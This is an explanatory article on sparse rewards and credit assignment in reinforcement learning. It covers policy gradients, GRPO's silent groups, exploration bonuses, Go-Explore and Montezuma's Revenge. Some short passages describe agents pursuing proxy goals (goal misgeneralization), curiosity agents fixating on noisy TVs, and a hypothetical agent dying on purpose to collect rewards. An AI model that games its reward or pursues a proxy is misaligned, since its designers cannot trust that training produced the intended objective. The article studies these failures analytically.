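# Sparse Rewards, Credit Assignment and the Objectives Reinforcement Learning Can Instill

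## What reinforcement learning rewards and what it instills

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, based on what happens. Training then changes the agent so that behavior that led to more reward becomes more frequent. Unlike supervised learning, which trains a system on examples with the correct answers attached, reinforcement learning does not show the agent the right action. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to make language models better at mathematics.

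Training can strengthen good behavior only after the agent has produced it on its own. An objective that is rewarded rarely, or only after a long series of actions, therefore provides very little training signal, and the agent may first learn some other behavior that is rewarded sooner. How much of a designer's objective the trained system can acquire under those conditions is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, and both require some terminology.

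### A maze with a prize at the exit

In a simple example, an agent is in a maze laid out on a grid. At each step it observes which square it is on and moves north, south, east or west. Reaching the prize at the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing moves. It assigns a probability to each of the four directions at every square. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights. An episode is one attempt, which starts at the entrance and ends when the agent finds the exit or runs out of time. A trajectory is the record of the squares and moves in an episode. The horizon is the number of moves over which consequences count toward reward. If every attempt stops after 200 moves, what would have happened at move 201 doesn't affect training.

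The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Designers often add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward k moves ahead by γ to the power k. With γ at 0.99, a reward 20 moves away counts for 0.82 of its value. With γ at 0.9, it counts for 0.12, and a reward 100 moves away counts for less than 0.00003. A low discount factor therefore acts like a short horizon, except that rewards lose weight gradually with distance instead of being cut off at a fixed point.

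For each square, the value function gives the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its current policy. A square next to the exit normally has a high value even though standing on it gives no reward. But the value depends on the policy as well as the maze, so if the agent always turns back at that square, the square's value is zero. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) states the formal problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

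### How a reward changes the policy

Many current methods change the weights by following the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises expected return fastest. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's online course on the subject, derives its simplest form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability of the agent's move at step t given the square it was in, R(τ) for the return of the whole episode, and E for the average over episodes under the current policy. To apply the formula, we run the agent through the maze many times. For each move it made, we work out which change in the weights would make that move more likely in that square, and multiply this change by the return of the episode. We then add up the results over the moves in each episode and average over the episodes.

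Expected return is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its return. A small change in the weights alters only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of expected return can be written as an average, which a program can estimate by sampling trajectories. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of a part that depends on the maze and a part that depends on the policy. The weights do not affect the maze, so the first part drops out of the gradient and the agent can learn without a map.

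The gradient estimate includes only terms for moves the agent made, each multiplied by the return. If a hundred episodes end without the prize, every term is zero and the weights don't change. The true gradient is not exactly zero as long as the policy has some chance of reaching the exit, but it is too small to show up in a hundred episodes.

### Better or worse than usual

The basic formula is noisy because it raises the probability of every move in a successful episode, including wrong turns. One fix is to credit each move only with the rewards that came after it. This helps in tasks with many small rewards but makes no difference in the maze, where the only reward comes after the last move.

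A second repair, subtracting a baseline from the return, does help. A baseline is any quantity that depends only on the current square, and OpenAI shows that subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The usual choice is the value function. The difference then estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same starting point. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left half the time, and left leads to the prize in 30% of episodes and right in 10%. The value of the fork is 0.2, so left has an advantage of +0.1 and right of −0.1. Single episodes are still misleading. An agent that goes right and succeeds anyway gets a push of +0.8 toward going right again, which is outweighed only by the many failures, at −0.2 each.

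Estimating a value function usually takes a second neural network, which requires a lot of memory and computation when the policy is a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this second network. The model answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and each answer receives a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. GRPO assigns this advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, since each token is an action for a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory by not using a value network but needs far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

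When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a single right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, or all eight right, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with k right answers out of G, the update equals a contrast between right and wrong answers multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. This factor is the standard deviation of the scores. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 when the answers split evenly, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero, but neither provides a training signal from eight wrong answers.

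A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. Using recorded solve rates for the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent, meaning every attempt gets the same reward. The figure includes both problems that are too hard and problems the model has already mastered, but only the former are cases of sparse reward.

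### Finding the reward and explaining it

The "sparse reward problem" consists of two difficulties that need different remedies, though people often speak of it as if it were one.

Exploration means trying behavior that the current policy does not favor. It fails when the agent never reaches the exit, because every return is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward. It becomes difficult once the agent does reach the exit. If the agent gets there on move 180, after three dead ends and repeated backtracking, it is unclear which of the 180 moves led to the reward.

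Pignatelli and colleagues trace the second problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how to distribute the credit among them. They define the problem as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but the first choice alone decides whether it gets the reward. The maze equivalent is a one-way door at the first fork. Moves after the door don't affect the reward, yet the basic formula multiplies them all by the same return. With unlimited episodes this does no harm, because the irrelevant moves turn up in successes and failures alike and the pushes cancel. With a few hundred episodes, the agent may pick up habits that happened to accompany a win.

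The problem is severe for language models. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for such models, Zhang (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GRPO assigns all of these tokens the same advantage, based on a single mark for the final answer. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs.

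Exploration and credit assignment are separate problems. If the maze agent had a recording of one successful run, it would no longer need to find a rewarded trajectory, but it would still be unclear which moves mattered. A perfect judge of which moves in a successful run led to the success would solve credit assignment, but wouldn't help an agent that never succeeds. Intermediate rewards, such as one for each new corridor, can ease both problems at once, but they also change what the agent is rewarded for.

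*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to think that exploration would remain a problem even if more computing power removed the noise from gradient estimates. The paper analyzes how many updates a learner needs when it has the exact gradient. For the ordinary policy gradient, the guarantees depend on how well the starting points of episodes cover the states that the best policy visits. Coverage is measured by dividing the share of time the best policy spends in each state by the probability of starting there, and taking the largest ratio. If the best policy spends 5% of its time in a corridor where one episode in 10,000 begins, the ratio is at least 500, and the bound on the number of updates grows with its square. If no episode starts there, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that ordinary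 gradient methods cannot avoid some dependence of this kind.

The natural policy gradient, a modified method, avoids this problem when gradients are exact, but its bounds depend on coverage again once it has to work from samples and approximations. Agarwal and colleagues describe a related problem in which gradients become vanishingly small once a policy assigns nearly all its probability to particular actions, even poor ones. An agent that has settled on one corridor rarely tries the others, so training barely changes its choice.

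### Three things called the goal

So far "the goal" of the maze agent has seemed obvious. In fact three different things go by that name.

The reward function is code that returns 1 when the agent's position matches the exit square. The intended objective is what the designers want, perhaps an agent that can find its way out of mazes in general. The learned objective is the goal that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations unlike its training. It describes the agent's behavior, and no part of the network need correspond to it.

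Suppose the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze and the prize is at the exit. Agents that head for exits, for prizes or for the top right corner all get the same return, so return gives the policy gradient no basis for favoring one over another. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, what the agent did before it received any reward, and which habit was rewarded first. The top right corner is a proxy here, meaning that it coincided with the intended objective during training but can stop doing so later. In experiments on goal misgeneralization, the proxy and the objective no longer coincide once the surroundings change, and agents skillfully pursue the wrong thing.

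An agent might also learn to pursue reward itself, but training on reward does not guarantee this. In the formula above, the training program uses R(τ) to scale the weight update after the episode. The maze agent observes squares but never its reward. For reasons like these, some researchers argue that trained agents generally do not aim at reward.

The claim that training "instilled" an objective can therefore mean several things. The weakest version is that the system acts on the objective during training. For example, the maze agent reaches the exit in the mazes it practiced on, and we can establish this from its recorded returns alone.

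A stronger claim is that the system acts on the objective in new situations, especially those where following the proxies would lead to different behavior. Training returns cannot establish this. To test it, someone has to move the exit to the bottom left, leave the prize in the corner, and see where the agent goes.

The strongest claim is that the system represents the objective and uses it to plan. In a maze, the network would encode where the exit is, predict where different moves lead, and choose among them accordingly. Good behavior in new mazes does not prove this, because an agent that always follows the wall on its right will get out of any maze whose inner walls all connect to the outer one, without representing the exit. Getting lost does not disprove it either, since an agent may plan for the exit using a bad map. Intervening in the network would give better evidence. If overwriting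 the encoded location of the exit with another square sends the agent to that square, the encoding functions as a goal.

These distinctions bear on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, can go with almost any level of intelligence. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which minds a given procedure will produce. For example, a mind could coherently have the final goal of reaching the exit of a maze with a million forks. But an agent that starts with random moves in that maze and gets a reward only at the exit will, for all practical purposes, never receive an update toward that goal. A particular training method may therefore be unable to instill a goal that a mind could have. Training on small mazes might still instill it indirectly, if the agent carried the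 goal of finding exits over to the huge maze without ever being rewarded there.

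## A chain of choices with one reward at the end

A simpler maze shows how fast the training signal fades as a task gets longer. The agent meets n forks in a row. At each fork, one branch leads on to the next and the other leads to a dead end, where the episode stops. Passing the last fork earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. If the agent picks the right branch with probability q at every fork, its chance of passing them all is q to the power n. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, this is also its expected reward:

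J = qⁿ

An agent that picks at random between the two branches has q = 0.5. With 20 forks its J is 1 in 1,048,576, so about one episode in a million succeeds.

### From success rate to gradient

Suppose the policy stores one number θ for each fork and converts it into a probability with the softmax function, which for two options is q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A θ of zero gives even odds, and raising θ moves q toward 1. The slope of this curve is q(1 − q). J is the product of the probabilities at all the forks, so a small change in one of them changes J at a rate equal to the product of the others, J/q. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient for each fork:

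∂J/∂θ = (J/q) · q(1 − q) = qⁿ(1 − q)

The factor (1 − q) reflects the room left for improvement at that fork. The other factor, the success rate of the whole chain, is the same for every fork. The agent faces the first fork in every episode, yet the gradient toward the right branch is as weak there as at the last fork, about 0.0000005 for 20 forks at even odds. A network that uses the same weights at all the forks adds these gradients together, which multiplies the gradient by n, but a factor of 20 does little to offset a success rate of about one in a million.

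If each update adds the exact gradient to θ, the agent needs about 226,000 updates to raise q from 0.5 to 0.6. It then needs only about 10,000 more to reach 0.9, because the gradient grows with the success rate. With 40 forks, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 116 billion updates.

Learning from sampled episodes is more abrupt. An agent that updates after every episode, at the same step size, changes nothing until its first success, which takes a million episodes on average. That success adds 0.5 to θ at every fork, which raises q to 0.62 and the success rate to about 1 in 13,000.

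The result also holds without forks and with more than two options. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives a general identity that includes language models as a special case. The gradient of an outcome's probability equals that probability times a direction, which is an average over the trajectories that end in the outcome. This direction stays bounded under a standard regularity condition, so an outcome that almost never happens contributes almost no gradient.

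### How much skill a long chain requires

For a chain of 100 forks, small differences in skill at each fork produce enormous differences in the signal.

| Chance of the right branch (q) | Success rate over 100 forks | Average episodes per success | Gradient for each fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 37,600 | 0.000003 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 169 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.0009 |

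An agent that makes a mistake at one fork in twenty succeeds more than 200 times as often as one that makes a mistake at one fork in ten. If GRPO trained the weaker agent with groups of eight attempts, about one group in 4,700 would contain a success. The gradient is largest when q is about 0.99 and shrinks above that, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to improve.

By the same formula, an agent succeeds at least 1% of the time on chains of up to 6 forks when q is 0.5, 43 when it is 0.9, 89 when it is 0.95 and 458 when it is 0.99. Whether an agent can learn a long task from the final reward alone therefore depends heavily on the skill it starts with. A language model gets much of that skill from pretraining, its earlier training to predict text.

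The chain is harder than many real tasks because a single mistake rules out the reward. In an ordinary maze the agent can turn around, so q in the formula becomes the chance of eventually getting past a fork, even after a mistake. Learning to recover from errors therefore raises the success rate, as does learning to avoid them.

### Why more samples do not help

Agarwal and colleagues prove a stricter version of this result. In their Proposition 4.1, the agent starts at one end of a chain of H + 2 states and has four actions in each. One action moves it along the chain, and the only reward comes from taking that action in the last state. The discount factor is H/(H + 1). The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves, with no softmax. The proposition covers any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability but, in every state, gives the right action less than the 1/4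 it would have under uniformly random choice.

For such a policy, the gradient and higher derivatives, up to order H/(40 log(2H)) − 1, are at most (1/3)^(H/4) in size. Some optimization methods escape flat regions by measuring curvature, but they would find almost none here. The limit on the order means that the result applies only to long chains, with H above about 560. At H = 1,000, it covers the gradient and the second derivatives, and the bound is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic.

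Meanwhile, the policy falls short of the best policy's reward by at least (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H. For H = 1,000, this bound is about 125, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 1,001.

The exact gradient is practically zero, so running a billion episodes instead of a thousand only brings the estimate closer to that tiny value. A learner that stops when the gradient is small would stop at its starting policy.

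In the maze of forks, the gradient is tiny but still points in the correct direction. The natural policy gradient uses this direction and rescales the gradient at each fork to offset how rarely the agent gets there. At fork i of n the rescaled gradient is q^(n−i), which equals 1 at the last fork however long the chain is, so the agent learns the maze from the end backward. The method loses this advantage when it has to estimate the gradient from samples, because an agent with even odds of choosing correctly at each fork reaches the last of 20 forks only about once in 524,000 episodes.

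It also helps to add terms to the objective that provide a gradient where the reward provides almost none. In *MADE*, Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) ran policy gradient methods on the chain of Agarwal and colleagues, using exact gradients to separate optimization from exploration. The plain method converged very slowly. It converged much faster with an added term that favors spreading probability over many actions, and faster still with one that favors visiting a wide range of states and actions.

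In the chain of Agarwal and colleagues, every episode begins at the far end from the reward, so one might suspect that the difficulty lies entirely in getting there. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, removed that explanation. Their agent starts equally often in every state, begins with a uniform policy and receives exact gradients. They constructed a problem with at most three actions per state on which the softmax policy gradient still needs a number of updates proportional to at least

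|S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

to come within 0.07 of the best average value. Here |S| is the number of states and c is a constant.

The construction is a chain of key states, each with many auxiliary states attached. The time needed to learn a key state grows at least roughly as the time for the key state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one key state took 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to credit assignment, since the value of an action in one state depends on what the agent has yet to learn in others. The result shows that starting the agent near the reward does not guarantee fast learning, but the construction is a worst case designed to be slow, so it does not show that ordinary tasks behave this way. *h1* (2025) and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning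 Dynamics* (2026) prove related exponential results for simplified models of long reasoning tasks.

### Discounting a distant reward

Agarwal and colleagues chose a discount factor that rises with the length of their chain, so that a reward that is H moves away always keeps more than a third of its value. With a fixed discount factor, a reward is worth less the farther away it is. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 moves away is worth 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 0.37.

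In the maze of forks, discounting changes the expected return to (γq)ⁿ, which is what a less skilled agent would get without discounting. For an agent with a q of 0.99 on 100 forks, the expected return is 0.37 without discounting and 0.13 with γ at 0.99. Discounting shrinks the reward but, unlike low skill, does not make it rarer, so a designer can offset it by multiplying the reward by a constant. This does not help when there are other rewards nearby, because multiplying them all by the same constant leaves their ratios unchanged. At γ = 0.99, an immediate reward of 0.001 is worth more than 20 times as much as a reward of 1 that is 1,000 moves away.

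Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calculate how far ahead a discounted learner needs to look. If the reward per move is at most R, everything after the first

T = (1/(1 − γ)) · log(R/(ε(1 − γ)))

moves changes the value of a policy by at most ε. With γ at 0.99, R at 1 and ε at 0.01, T is about 921 moves. Whatever happens after that, even a reward of 1 on every move forever, adds no more than 0.01 to a total that could be as high as 100.

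### How much information a score contains

Another way to see the limit is to count how much an agent can learn from the score itself. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This quantity, the binary entropy, measures how unpredictable the score is. It is 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from failing again.

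With 20 forks and even odds at each, a million episodes therefore yield about 21 bits. Identifying the one right route among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, so the bit count and the success rate both imply that the agent needs about a million episodes. If the agent could instead continue past its mistakes and receive a separate mark for each of the 20 choices, every mark would provide 1 bit, and one episode would identify the whole route.

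Reinforcement learning for language models is usually compared with pretraining, where every token of text provides some information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass or fail gets less than 1 bit for all of them, and an agent on a million-token task gets less than 1 bit for the whole million. Scoring partial success would raise these limits. The essay notes that the figures are upper limits and don't measure how much a model actually learns or how useful the information is.

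Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* provides some indirect evidence that the amounts are small. The company trained a language model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. The company then repeated the training with the original weights frozen, adjusting only about 3 million added weights, and the model performed as well as when the full network was trained. The bit count predicts this result, but the result would also follow if the required change to the model were simple for some other reason.

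How much information an agent still needs depends on how well it already performs. With a q of 0.95 on 20 forks, the agent already succeeds 36% of the time. It needs only about 1.5 more bits to identify the right route, and each episode provides up to 0.94. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why reinforcement learning can improve language models rapidly, sometimes in as few as ten updates. The score carries little information, but all of it concerns success at the task, unlike most of what a model learns from predicting text. The post describes this argument as speculative. However, it notes that further training on a model's own successful answers works less well than the policy gradient, even though it gives a signal on every token. This is the opposite of what one would expect from counting bits alone. The post also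 notes that so few bits could not teach a model language from scratch.

### Algorithms that solve the chain

An episode reveals more than its score. An agent that runs into a dead end at fork 7 has found out which branch is wrong there, even though its reward was 0. The basic policy gradient does not use this information. An agent that remembered its dead ends would need at most 21 episodes to get through 20 forks, because each failure would rule out the wrong branch at one fork.

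Kearns and Singh turned this idea into a general algorithm called E3, for Explicit Explore or Exploit. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there and records where it led. Once the agent has tried every action in a state often enough to predict the results accurately, the state counts as known. The agent builds a partial map from the known states, with one extra state standing for everything unexplored. It then makes two plans on this map, one to collect as much reward as possible and one to reach that extra state.

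Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of the plans is always good. If the best policy stays within the known states, the agent can use its map to find a policy nearly as good. If the best policy leaves them, there must be a reasonably likely route out, which the agent can also find. Each trip outside the known states adds to the record, and the number of states is finite, so exploration must eventually end. The number of actions E3 needs grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of states and the horizon.

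*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gets a similar guarantee without a separate plan for exploring. Its agent assumes that any action it has not tried enough gives the maximum possible reward, and then does whatever looks best. In the chain, this leads the agent to keep trying new actions until it finds the real reward or runs out of things to try. Agarwal and colleagues cite both algorithms to show that their own result does not rule out learning in general. The vanishing gradient limits local search from a poor starting policy, but an agent that explores systematically can learn from a single reward at the end of the chain.

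The guarantees of both algorithms are loose. For 22 states, plans of 20 moves and an error of 0.1, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula requires more than five trillion trials of each action before a state counts as known. The formula has to cover environments where actions have random results, but in a chain where actions have fixed results, one trial of each is enough.

Learning a value function also helps, by passing reward backward. After a success, the agent raises its estimate for the state just before the reward. The next time it passes through the state before that, it raises that state's estimate too, and so on toward the start. If the agent stores the successful episode and replays it in reverse, a single pass can carry the value back to the first fork. From then on, reaching a promising state provides a signal even when the agent fails later. But if all the estimates start at zero,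 they stay at zero until the first success. Kearns and Singh point out that the classic convergence proof for Q-learning, a widely used method of this kind, assumes that the agent visits every state infinitely often and gives no strategy for doing so.

E3 and R-max also depend on what the agent can observe. Suppose we replace the 20 forks with a lock that has 20 two-way switches and opens only when all of them are right. The success rate and policy gradient stay the same, but no switch shows whether it is set correctly. An agent that never repeats a combination still needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Describing the lock in E3's terms would take a separate state for every possible sequence of settings so far, more than two million in all, so a guarantee polynomial in the number of states is little help.

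Kearns and Singh note both limits. They assume that the agent can observe its state, and they leave very large numbers of states to future work. Generating text with a language model involves far more states than the lock, because each state consists of the prompt and all the tokens written so far. A method that has to try every action in every state can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

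## Montezuma's Revenge and the search for a first reward

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of sparse reward. The player searches an underground maze for keys and jewels, and the first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player climbs down a ladder, gets down a rope, climbs down a second ladder, jumps over a moving skull and climbs up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five stages. This has the same structure as the chain of forks, except that each stage takes many joystick moves and has its own probability. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million time steps.

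DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image, shows the effect. In results published in 2015, it scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge* but averaged about 400 points at *Breakout*, where every brick the ball hits earns points. A professional human tester averaged about 32 at *Breakout*.

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, though, and random play of that length would reach the key about a hundred times or more. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) conclude that poor exploration did not necessarily cause the early failures. They note that later methods reliably average about 2,500 points without special exploration techniques. Part of the difficulty was learning from a reward the agent had already found.

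### Paying the agent for novelty

One remedy pays the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited. In a small maze a program can count the visits. In an Atari game the exact same screen seldom appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count, based on a model that assigns a probability to each screen:

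N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Here ρ is the probability the model assigns to the screen before training on it again, and ρ′ is the probability it assigns afterward. If the model only counts frames and the screen has appeared once in 100, ρ is 1/100, ρ′ is 2/101, and the formula gives exactly 1. A model that generalizes across similar screens gives a new screen a higher count if it resembles familiar ones. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely unfamiliar screen, 0.05 at a count of 1 and 0.005 at a count of 100.

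With this bonus, a DQN-style agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points, although Burda and colleagues list the method's average as 3,700.

Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. A second network learns to predict the next screen, and the agent's bonus grows with the prediction error. The error normally shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, but it never shrinks for random events. An agent could therefore collect the bonus forever by standing in front of a television that shows static, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the first proposed solution to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The solution was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error, but Burda and colleagues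 point out that improvement takes a lot of computation to measure.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Two types of curious agent then learned to reach the maze's reward much more slowly, though some eventually reached it consistently in long runs.

*Montezuma's Revenge* also had a noisy TV problem. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, Burda and colleagues used sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next action will take it into the adjoining room. The agent with the surprise bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent without the bonus averaged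 2,497. Both used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method.

Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND), which replaces predicting the next screen with a prediction problem that always has a fixed answer. A network with fixed random weights converts the current screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited, and its error is the agent's bonus. The agent therefore soon stops earning a bonus for going back and forth between two familiar rooms. RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and one run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. In *Pitfall!*, another game with sparse rewards, RND found no positive reward.

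RND only partly solves the noisy-TV problem, because every frame of static is a new image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and RND's bonus was highest when it was watching. PPO without a bonus was not distracted by the television. The only agent with a curiosity bonus to beat PPO combined RND with an added memory, and it did so by a small margin.

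### What a bonus does to the objective

An agent with a novelty bonus trains on the sum of two rewards, the game's points and the bonus. The bonus is a dense reward, since there is nearly always something slightly less familiar nearby. Burda and colleagues tested its influence by removing the points. The agent still found more than half of the rooms, and 21 in one run. In four of five runs, its best score was 6,700, higher than the human average.

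The agent picked up keys because they open doors to new rooms, though someone who saw only that score might conclude that it had learned to play for points. Its scores were not consistently high, because it got no reward for picking up the same objects once doing so had become familiar.

Agents trained on both rewards also did things that made little sense for scoring. After collecting every reward they could get reliably, they kept jumping over the skull, moving between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain relatively novel. Replacing the game's reward can also distort behavior. Another agent in this game, trained on a learned reward, stayed on a ladder.

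The two rewards also worked best with different horizons. Raising the discount factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but the same change for the bonus made it worse. The researchers let the bonus count beyond the end of a game, so that dying would not cancel the value of future discoveries. Doing the same for points would have rewarded an agent for collecting an early prize, dying on purpose and starting again.

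RND agents still did not finish the first level regularly. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors. The player therefore has to save two keys by passing up doors that would give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty beyond the last doors did not give the agent enough incentive to save the keys, and it did so only rarely, by chance.

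### Starting closer to the reward

Salimans and Chen kept the game's reward and changed where episodes start. They recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Early in training, every episode began near the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. Training continued until the agent could play from the beginning.

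At each stage the agent already knows most of what comes next, so it has only a short stretch to learn. In the maze of 20 forks, learning the forks one at a time, starting from the exit, takes roughly 20², or 400, steps instead of about a million. Salimans and Chen confirmed this change from exponential to quadratic growth in a small environment of this type. They report that the demonstration did little good without the gradual retreat.

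The trained agent scored 74,500. It beat the recording by collecting more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game Salimans and Chen had not known about. An agent rewarded for copying the recording would have had no reason to do either.

However, much of its skill depended on the game playing out in a familiar way. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action with a probability of 0.25 at every frame, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also did much worse on *Gravitar* and *Pitfall!*. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not check how much the results varied between runs.

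Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues did without the human recording in *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021). Their method, Go-Explore, addresses two weaknesses they saw in earlier exploration methods. An agent may forget how to get back to a promising place, which they call detachment, or its random exploratory actions may throw it off course on the way there, which they call derailment.

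Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse gray image and groups similar images into a cell. The program picks a cell, restores the game to the state saved there and takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the last one so that the character keeps moving in one direction. It then saves any new cells, and it replaces an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier version, used no neural network in this phase. In the maze of forks, an agent that always resumed from the farthest fork it had reached would need about two tries per fork, or 40 in total.

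The saved routes are fixed sequences of moves, so they fail as soon as anything in the game changes. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the routes as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's backward method, this time training with sticky actions. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, nearly four times the previous best of 11,618 under the same conditions.

When the researchers defined cells by the room, the character's position, the level and the keys it held, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. That version needed hand-written code to read those features from the screen. Another version could not restore saved states, so it trained a policy to travel back to chosen cells. With similar hand-defined cells, it averaged 97,728.

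A simulated robot arm allowed a more direct comparison between Go-Explore and novelty bonuses. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none, despite having 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. Since Go-Explore and the count-based agent used the same cells, the difference is good evidence that returning to a place before exploring from it matters.

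In the two-phase version, the final policy trains on the game's own reward, changed only by rescaling. The choice of cells affects which experiences the policy learns from, but holding a key earns no extra reward. The version that travels back to cells is a partial exception, because it also trains the policy to reach particular places.

### Craftax and its 67 achievements

Craftax, a survival game with nine floors that draws on *NetHack*, gives rewards throughout the game. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and armor, and fights its way down to a final boss. Each of the 67 achievements gives a reward the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best average result was 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) stated that, as far as its authors knew, no trained algorithm had got beyond the first four floors.

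Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, reported an agent that achieved a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It started with random weights and no demonstrations, and trained for 20 billion steps using PPO and a network with memory. It reached dungeon level 6, two levels above the final boss. Some achievements give more reward than others, so the 71% isn't the share of achievements the agent completed.

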